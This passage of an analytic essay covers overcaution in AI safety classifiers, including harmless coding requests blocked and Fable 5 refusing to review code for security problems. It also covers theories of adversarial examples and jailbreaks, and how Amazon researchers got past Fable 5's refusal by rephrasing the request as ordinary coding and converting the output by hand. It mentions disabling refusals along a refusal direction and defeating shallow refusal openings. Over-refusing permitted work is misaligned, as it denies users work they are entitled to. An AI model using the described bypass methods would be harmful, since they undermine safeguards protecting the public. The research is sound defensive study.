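| Randomized smoothing | Certify a language model using some measure of distance between texts, then collect real jailbreaks | Most real jailbreaks fall inside the certified distance |
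| Circuit breakers | Have the same skilled people hold long conversations with the original and the altered model | Far more effort per success on the altered model |
| Rapid response | Fix the method, let attackers invent new strategies, and give the method one example of each | Each strategy nearly stops working within the promised time, and old ones stay blocked |
| CaMeL and similar designs | Let attackers plant text in front of a working assistant with real permissions | No damage that the rules should have prevented, and users who keep the protection switched on |

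Randomized smoothing is the least likely to pass its test. Two requests can mean the same thing without sharing a word, so a distance large enough to cover most rewordings of a harmful request would probably also cover many harmless ones. The test for CaMeL is the most practical, because companies already run assistants that read email and web pages.

Any of these tests needs several attackers. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Results also varied greatly between scenarios. Attacks succeeded at similar rates overall against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. A researcher who tested only that scenario would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.4 was safer overall.

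In testing whether a defense stops new attacks, the number of different kinds of attack matters more than the number of prompts. If a defense stops all ten of a random sample of new kinds, up to 26% of such kinds could still beat it, at 95% confidence. It would have to stop 59 in a row to lower that limit to 5%. FAR.AI's collection has 67 techniques, and developers may already have trained against many of them.

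## Have broken defenses led to theories that predict?

In 2020 Carlini saw no new lesson in how thirteen image defenses had failed. Researchers could still learn why models fail even if every defense they build is broken, and Lakatos would give them credit if their explanations predicted something new. They have proposed many explanations, but a survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), found none that everyone accepted for adversarial examples, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) report the same in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Researchers have nevertheless tested predictions from several of these explanations.

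### The linearity hypothesis

The researchers who found adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013 suspected that the networks were too nonlinear. If so, the misclassified images would lie in tiny pockets among the ordinary ones, where a deliberate search could find them but random sampling almost never would. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that the networks are too linear.

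A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each of *n* values by at most *ε*. The most damaging choice is to push every value in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which shifts the total by

*ε* · *m* · *n*

where *m* is the average size of the weights. Each change is too small to see, but there are thousands of them. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a limit of 8/255 and weights of size 0.1, the total shifts by 9.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.17. Deep networks are not linear as a whole, but engineers make them out of nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected deep networks to have the same weakness.

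If so, one step along the signs of the gradient should fool a deep network without a long search. This worked on one deep network, which misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The hypothesis also explained transfer, in which an image altered to fool one classifier also fools another that was trained separately. The two classifiers often give the same wrong label, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples lie in tiny regions specific to each network. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all these networks resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. To test this, they took images that had fooled a deep network and showed them to two simpler classifiers, one linear and one strongly nonlinear. When the linear classifier also made a mistake, it gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time.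 The matching rate for the nonlinear classifier's mistakes was 54.3%, and choosing randomly among the nine wrong digits would give a rate of 11%. Linearity seems to explain many of the shared mistakes, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that it does not explain all of them.

A better defense did follow, mainly because the new attack took so little compute that researchers could run it throughout training. Doing so cut the network's error on the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later built a more durable defense by training against an attack that searched longer.

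Attempts to make networks less linear did worse. Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deep, strongly nonlinear networks to be accurate. Another survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), reports that thermometer encoding was also based on the linearity hypothesis and, like other defenses, failed because it only obfuscated gradients.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linearity assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A typical image classifier is exactly linear within each small region of possible images, but its gradient changes from one region to the next. They calculated where these regions begin and end along the straight line from an image to its altered version. The hypothesis implies that both images should lie in one region, but the line crossed many, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The gradient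 at the original image was also a poor guide to the gradient along the way, with an average error above 250%. Adversarially trained networks, which were more resistant, were also more linear, with up to five times fewer regions along such lines.

This refutes the assumption as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it, but the predictions it led to still came true. The one-step attack works as long as enough of the signs are right, and a very linear network can be hard to fool if its slopes are small. Newton also started from a model of the planets that he knew was false. By Lakatos's standard, the linearity hypothesis was progressive, even though it was wrong about what happens close to an image.

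### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the cause lies in the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with particular labels, and a classifier trained only for accuracy will use these patterns whether or not people can see them. Suppose a fine texture is 0.02 brighter than average in most pictures of cats and 0.02 darker in most pictures of dogs. The texture helps to tell cats from dogs, but an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can reverse it.

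To define this exactly, let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let a feature *f* be any function that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0,

meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0.

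A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

If adversarial changes consist partly of such features, a classifier that learns from those changes alone should still recognize ordinary pictures, whereas it should learn nothing useful if the changes only exploit quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in four steps.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They picked a new label for each training image and altered the image slightly until the classifier gave that label.
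3. They stored the altered image under the new label. A person would still see a dog, but the label might be "cat".
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images only and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

They chose the new labels in two ways. In one version they picked labels at random, so an image's visible content gave almost no information about its label. In the other they followed a fixed rule, such as relabeling every dog as a cat. A classifier that learned from the visible content would then call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly every test image wrong. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images for CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet.

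| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The classifier trained under the fixed rule scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, even though every feature a person could see in its training images would have led it to the wrong answer.

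Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the faint patterns from the training images. They rebuilt the images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained classifier relied on. A new classifier, given only ordinary training on the rebuilt images, was accurate and had some resistance to attack. When they rebuilt the images using an ordinary classifier's features instead, the classifier trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance.

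They explain transfer by saying that separately trained networks learn the same faint patterns. If so, the network designs that learn most from the mislabeled images should also be the easiest to fool with transferred attacks. This held for the five designs they tested.

### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper that August. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were skeptical at first, but both independently repeated the mislabeled-image experiment and got it to work, according to the journal's overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

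Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, identified another mechanism that contributes to accuracy when the labels are random. Making an image of a dog very slightly more catlike, in a way a person could in principle see, creates a weak link between visible features and the new label, which a classifier can learn. Goh calculated that this explains at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. He found no evidence of it under the fixed rule, where the visible features point firmly to the wrong answer. The fixed-rule results are therefore better evidence, even though the accuracy is lower.

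In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He looked for changes that would fool one classifier but not ten others he had trained for the same task, then repeated the experiment under a fixed rule. The table shows his results when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
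|---|---|---|
| Fools the classifier it targets | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained classifier in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran also made an artificial task in which a network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple classifier can do this while resisting very large changes to the images. He gave a tenth of the images the wrong label and trained a network until it fitted almost all of them, including the mislabeled ones. Tiny changes then fooled it on nearly every test image. When he stopped the training early, the network was robust. The weakness came from overfitting, since the data contained no faint patterns that could have caused it.

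Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argued that fixing faults in the network will not remove the ones that do come from such features. This claim is narrower than many readers had understood, but it still has testable consequences. Their explanation of transfer implies that examples which do not transfer should also be useless for training, and Nakkiran's examples fit this prediction, since they neither transferred nor were useful for training.

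His figures suggest the effect varies. With the standard attack, his classifier labeled 23.7% of ordinary images correctly but gave 40.4% the label that the fixed rule would assign, so it had relied more on visible features than on faint ones. With a different limit on the changes, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, so the faint features mattered more.

Researchers still disagree about these features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that both kinds of adversarial example exist and tries to tell them apart.

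No better defense came directly from this work. Training on the rebuilt images gives some resistance, but rebuilding them requires a classifier that is already resistant. The theory helps explain why adversarial training works, since the training stops a classifier from gaining by relying on features that an attacker can reverse. It also implies that a defense will fail if it lets the classifier use those features. The broken defenses of 2020 are consistent with this, but nobody used the theory to predict which of them would fail.

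### Superposition

More recent work looks at how networks store information. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so it has to give them overlapping directions. This is called superposition. When the network reads off the strength of feature *j*, it gets

*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ),

where *a*ⱼ is the true strength, the sum runs over all the other features, and *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ measures the overlap between two directions. Few features are active in an ordinary image, so the sum is small. An attacker can activate many at once. Raising a hundred other features by 0.1 each, with overlaps of 0.05, adds 0.5 to a feature that the image may not contain at all.

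Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used this idea to calculate the most effective attack on small artificial networks, then searched for attacks with a standard gradient method. The cosine similarity between the calculated attacks and those found by the search was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions. When a network had enough dimensions to keep all its features apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The theory also predicts that attacks will transfer between networks that arrange their features alike. Transfer succeeded 5% of the time when the training data left the arrangement to chance and 98% when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

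The evidence from realistic classifiers is weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but ordinary accuracy fell to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation only 0.16. The theory therefore works best on networks too inaccurate to be useful. Weight decay, a common training technique, can produce the same crowding without a deliberate squeeze, and at high settings it raised the correlation to 0.79.

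Gorton and Lewis tested the reverse prediction, that adversarial training should reduce superposition. It did in small artificial networks. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-sized classifier, so they measured how well a simpler model could reconstruct the classifier's activations from a few features at a time, which should be easier when features overlap less. The reconstruction was better for more robust classifiers. They argue in a footnote that a hypothesis deserves credit for predicting something surprising even if someone can later explain it another way, and Lakatos would have agreed. They also list six older findings that superposition could explain, including the mislabeled-image result. Those count for less, since it is much easier to fit a theory to results that are already known.

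Neither paper offers a new defense. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but that other causes also exist. This is probably true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can say that any attack that doesn't fit the theory has another cause.

### Why safety training misses some requests

Theories of jailbreaks are newer and less exact. Wei and colleagues attributed jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalization. If they were right, attacks designed around these two weaknesses should beat models already trained against known jailbreaks. In 2023 such attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests tested, including all 32 drawn from the model developers' own safety tests. Another 317 requests came from a set the researchers did not look at until they had collected their data.

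They also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, since a larger model can interpret more kinds of input that its safety training never covered. Their second prediction was that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, because otherwise attackers can exploit abilities that the safeguard lacks. Anthropic later found that its classifiers improved with a larger underlying model and more kinds of disguise, which fits the second prediction. Its linear probe doesn't contradict that prediction, despite being so simple, because it reads the model's own activations and so benefits from all of the model's processing of the input.

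This account is weak because it rarely rules anything out. Researchers can attribute almost any successful jailbreak to one of the two causes afterward, but neither idea specifies which attacks will fail. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and concludes that researchers still do not understand well enough why particular attacks work.

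### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more precise theory, that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. If safety training did little more than teach the model to open this way, then supplying the same opening should make a model without safety training safe.

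Qi and colleagues tried this on two such models. With no required opening, the models gave harmful replies to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates were 2.1% and 1.0%, about the same as for models with safety training. The models without safety training had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing do not usually go on to help.

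Qi and colleagues also gave the same harmful reply to versions of a model with and without safety training, and compared the probabilities each assigned to the next token at every point in the reply. The probabilities differed greatly at the start and much less later on. The researchers suggest that the training examples explain this. People who write examples of good replies don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. When a model is trained on its own replies, it soon learns to open with a refusal, so it rarely produces a harmful opening that the training could correct.

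This account predicts that any attack which prevents the usual opening will get past most of the safety training, and it gives a single explanation for several kinds of attack that had seemed unrelated. It also suggests a repair, training the model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues report that this often improved resistance to several common attacks.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea by doing safety training in stages. The staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly over the whole reply as a standard method did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. The models trained in stages also better resisted attacks on the opening of the reply, as the theory predicts.

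*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal that a reply is harmful grows stronger as the reply continues, but is clear only at certain tokens, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Its defense inserts that marker partway through a reply and reads the model's internal state there. If this is right, safety training mainly affects the start of a reply, but the model keeps detecting harm long after that.

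Of these theories, this one is the most closely connected to defenses. The repairs follow from the explanation, as Lakatos required, and they have had some success. But most of the attacks they stop are the kind the theory was developed to explain. It gives much less reason to expect protection when an attacker disguises a request so well that the model does not recognize the harm.

### A direction for refusal

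In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied chat models that refuse nearly all harmful requests. In each model, they found one direction in the activations that seemed to control refusal. The model largely stopped refusing when they suppressed activity along this direction, and refused even harmless requests when they added it. These results are strong evidence that the direction controls refusal, because the researchers changed the model rather than just observing a correlation.

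*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two 2025 studies that complicate the original claim. In one, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. In the other, Zhao and colleagues separated the direction for refusing from a direction for recognizing harm, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, but pushing a model along any of them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The original claim oversimplified how models represent refusal, but it still describes fairly well what happens when somebody intervenes on a model.

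Zhao and colleagues' result matters most for defenders. If a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing without stopping it from recognizing harm, a monitor that detects that recognition directly should catch attacks that refusal training misses. Anthropic's probes work roughly this way. Circuit breakers did too, to some extent, and attackers found ways around them.

### Who benefits from an explanation

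Attackers have usually been the first to benefit from these theories. Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast new attack with their theory, and Wei and colleagues used theirs to design better jailbreaks. Nakkiran pointed out that the method in the mislabeled-image experiment could also be used to sabotage training. Someone who could make invisible changes to every training image, without changing the labels, could cause a classifier to confuse cats with birds.

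An attacker needs only one weakness, and an explanation can help find it, but a defender has to remove the weakness without ruining the model. That is hard because most of these explanations attribute the weakness to something developers want to keep. Nearly linear parts make networks easy to train, faint patterns make them more accurate, and superposition lets a network of a given size store more. Competing objectives exist because people want models to be helpful as well as safe. Shallow safety training is the main exception, because developers don't want refusals to depend on the first few words of a response. That may be why the theory led to a repair so quickly.

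Whether attackers or defenders benefit more also depends on who has the model's parameters. Anyone who has them can use the refusal direction to disable the model's refusals, so for models that anyone can download, the discovery mainly helps attackers. A commercial chatbot's developer can see and change its activations but its users cannot, so knowledge of the model's internals helps the defender more as long as the developer keeps the parameters private.

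Lakatos judged theories by whether they predict new facts, so a theory of why defenses fail can count as progress even if it doesn't lead to a better defense. By his standard, research on why image classifiers fail has been progressive. The linearity theory predicted the one-step attack, the theory of non-robust features predicted that classifiers could learn from mislabeled images, and the superposition theory predicted the direction of individual attacks, at least in small networks. The later theories also explain much of what the earlier ones did, including why attacks transfer between models. Theories of jailbreaks have a shorter record, and researchers tested several of them mainly on small models from 2023 and 2024.

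This credit does not automatically extend to defense research, which has to earn its own by stopping held-out attacks. Adversarial training has done so within its limits, and deeper safety training may be starting to.

None of these theories has yet correctly predicted which defenses will survive, which is harder than predicting that a new defense will fail, since nearly all of them do. Before the next large study of published defenses, supporters of each theory could write down which defenses they expect to survive, against which attacks, and why. A theory that identified the few survivors in advance would be useful to defenders even if it did not tell them how to build a better defense.

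## What repairs cost and whether the claims shrink

After a successful attack, developers can save a defense without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They can make it block more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, or they can claim less for it, so that the attack no longer counts as a failure. Lakatos objected to the second method because he wanted each version of a theory to predict more than the one before. Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 raises both problems.

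### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

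Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the next day mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that President Trump approved the decision.

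The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check anyone's nationality, so it shut out all users that night. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The parties disagree about what Amazon had found. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive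 work, which its safeguards block out of caution.

Axios attributes the government's side to unnamed sources. They described the report as evidence that Amazon had accessed parts of Mythos that threaten national security. An administration official said other models posed no such threat because none passed the bar Mythos had set. Another source blamed a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

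These accounts are partly about different things. Anthropic compared the bypass's output with what other models could produce, while the officials seem to have worried about what else Fable 5 might do once someone had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's comparison covers the tasks in Amazon's report, so it is good evidence about those tasks and weaker evidence about others.

Most of the outside criticism was aimed at the government. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, to review Amazon's report, and according to Techzine, she says she is the only external expert to have read it. In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems, and the researchers then made an ordinary coding request and converted the output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris urged the government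 to lift the controls because defenders need to find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the security expert Alex Stamos also said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. More than a hundred specialists asked for an end to the ban.

The critics don't fully agree on whether this was a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk, while Techzine reports that she thought no jailbreak had occurred.

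### What the new classifier does

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, which goes further than Anthropic's statement.

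The 99% figure is for the attack that prompted the repair, so it counts for very little by Lakatos's standard. Anthropic published no figure for held-out attacks alongside it.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's own tests, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. For the tasks in Amazon's report, the repair may therefore change little except which model answers. If Anthropic is right that those tasks are low-risk, the repair has inconvenienced programmers for very little safety. But officials worried about what else the bypass could reach, and if they were right to, the repair's value depends mainly on whether the new classifier stops related techniques aimed at more dangerous tasks.

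### The safety margin

Some of the false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets the classifier's threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose the library's check on replies gives each draft a score from 0 to 100. In a month the chatbot drafts 10,000 harmless replies, with scores averaging 40, and 100 replies that would give away an ending, with scores averaging 70. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The librarian can choose the threshold.

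| Block replies scoring above | Endings missed (of 100) | Harmless replies blocked (of 10,000) | Extra harmless replies blocked per extra ending caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 31 | 62 | |
| 60 | 16 | 228 | about 11 |
| 55 | 7 | 668 | about 50 |
| 50 | 2 | 1,587 | about 200 |

Protecting the last few endings means blocking far more harmless replies than protecting the first few. None of these changes makes the check better at recognizing an ending. A better check might raise the average score of the revealing replies from 70 to 80. With a threshold of 60, it would then miss 2 endings instead of 16 and still block only 228 harmless replies.

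Psychologists and engineers who study detection separate the two kinds of change with a quantity called *d*′:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful items blocked) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless items blocked)

Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the guarantee for randomized smoothing. In the example, *d*′ is 3 in every row of the table and 4 for the better check. When a developer reports that a repair blocks more attacks and also more harmless requests, readers need both rates from before and after the repair to tell whether the defense has improved. Anthropic has given only part of this information for Fable 5.

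A margin does help against jailbreaks. Suppose a reader finds a disguise that lowers every reply's score by 10 points. With the threshold at 60, half of the revealing replies get through, but with the threshold at 50, only 16% do. At the lower threshold, the disguise releases the replies that used to score between 50 and 60. In ordinary traffic, about 1,360 replies in that range are harmless and 14 reveal an ending.

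Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by similar reasoning. A minor jailbreak lets through requests that the classifier was blocking only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic places every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 in the minor group.

A weakness of this reasoning is that attackers don't send ordinary traffic. The reader with the disguise will use it only on questions about endings, so the 1,360 harmless replies don't reduce the library's risk from that reader. The margin also fails against a stronger disguise. If the disguise lowers scores by 30 points, 84% of the revealing replies pass even with the threshold at 50.

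Meanwhile, the repairs get in the way of harmless users every day. The Resilient Cyber post gives a first-hand account of using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks and being stopped by the classifier, which switched the user to Opus 4.8. Moussouris titled a post of July 2 "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

### The same trade-off in image classifiers

Researchers who defended image classifiers had met this problem years earlier. Adversarial training left Mądry and colleagues' classifier with 87.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, when undefended classifiers were reaching about 95%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), offered a reason why some loss might be unavoidable. They used a task like Tramèr and Boneh's, with one strong clue, which is right with probability *p*, and many weak clues that an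 attacker can reverse. They proved that if a classifier is right on a share 1 − *δ* of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

*δ* · *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the strong clue is right 95% of the time, a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right on 95% of both ordinary and attacked inputs.

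To be right more than 95% of the time, the classifier has to follow the weak clues whenever they conflict with the strong one. An attacker can create that conflict by reversing the weak clues, and the classifier then gives the wrong answer because it follows them.

Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020) that real images are not like this. In CIFAR-10, images with different labels are several times further apart than the largest change the attacker may make, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. Later results partly support them. The best classifier on the RobustBench list labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and is far more robust than the 2017 classifier. Undefended classifiers had passed 99% by then, so robust classifiers are still less accurate, though the gap has shrunk.

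Cybersecurity requests are a harder case than images because a defender and an attacker may send the same words, and no classifier can separate identical texts. In a second post after the model's return, Anthropic accepts this for what it calls high-risk dual use, such as testing a network by breaking into it. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to refuse these tasks until the company has better ways to limit them to people it can trust. A developer who knew more about its users could reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold cannot do.

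### Scoring refusal and helpfulness together

Some tests now measure unsafe compliance and over-refusal together. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes an early one with 450 prompts. The test pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar unsafe prompts, so a model that reacts only to alarming words scores poorly. The lab marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the better models.

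Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader index on December 1. The index combines five evaluations, one of which tries common adversarial techniques. Its harmful and harmless requests cover the same kinds of harm. The testers reach commercial models through each company's own service, but run downloadable ones without any separate safety classifier, as an attacker could. The final score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusal.

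A single score still doesn't show where the refusal threshold was set. Suppose the score is a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests and one third on answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score about 67, the same as a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones. Reporting the two rates separately is more informative. The harmful requests in the index are also limited to ones that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the index's results easier to agree on, but disputes like the one over Fable 5 concern requests that do have a legitimate use.

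### Monster-barring

Whether Anthropic saved its defense by claiming less is a separate question from what the repair cost. Lakatos discussed this sort of rescue in *Proofs and Refutations*, which appeared as a book in 1976. It is a dialogue in which a teacher and students argue about a formula of Euler's. For any polyhedron with *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* faces,

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

For a cube, corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One student offers a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another replies that this is not a real polyhedron and changes the definition to exclude it. When the class finds that two tetrahedra joined along an edge give 3, he changes the definition again. Lakatos called this monster-barring. The student can keep the formula forever this way, but he learns very little about polyhedra.

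Lakatos thought it was sometimes right to narrow a claim. A more careful student looks for the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube. The proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube, so she restricts the formula to polyhedra that can be flattened this way. Her theorem covers fewer shapes than the original, but she bases the restriction on why the formula works, and she can use it to judge shapes that nobody has brought up yet.

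On one reading, Anthropic's claim that the bypass reached only low-risk tasks is monster-barring. People had heard that Fable 5 had very strong safeguards, someone got past them within days, and Anthropic published its detailed list of what the classifiers should and should not block only after the model's return. Anthropic counts finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models can find them too, but it counts developing exploits as high-risk and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. That looks like something the classifiers were meant to stop, even if Haiku 4.5 could have written the same code.

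Anthropic may instead have been stating the proper scope of its claim. By its own account, it had said at launch that probably no model will ever be completely resistant to jailbreaks, and had enlarged the margin before anyone attacked it. It let models find vulnerabilities on the grounds that defenders gain more from this than attackers, which is an old and common view in computer security. Unlike the student's ban on the hollow cube, its defense also rested on a test it could have failed. If the weaker models had failed at the tasks in Amazon's report, the bypass would have given attackers something new, and Anthropic could not have called it minor.

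The second reading seems right for most of what Amazon found, though the first has some merit for the exploit. Moussouris's description suggests that a script that checks whether a repair works may be a borderline case. But Anthropic's argument would be stronger if it had published that distinction before June 9, because anyone can write a definition that excludes a known failure.

### Severity scales

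Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a general scale for judging how much a jailbreak matters, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The draft rates a jailbreak on four axes.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
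- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the last. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it, which makes it harder to make excuses later. However, a score of zero for capability gain sets the level at CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass belongs at CJS-0, although the technique was in the news within a week.

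The baseline for the first axis changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

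This is reasonable for measuring the harm that one jailbreak adds, but it is a poor measure of whether a defense works. Suppose five companies' models share a weakness that helps attackers with some dangerous task. Each company can point out that the other four models have the same weakness, so each scores the jailbreak zero and none has to fix it, even though attackers would lose that help if all five fixed it. The excuse is better if people can download one of the five models, because nobody can repair the downloaded copies.

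0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty program for AI vulnerabilities, scores techniques from 0 to 10, with up to 4 points depending on how many models and vendors a technique affects. A technique that beats everyone's safeguards therefore scores higher, whereas under Anthropic's scale its success on other models can be a reason to ignore it. 0DIN's scale is suited to measuring how widespread a weakness is, and Anthropic's to deciding whether engineers need to respond immediately.

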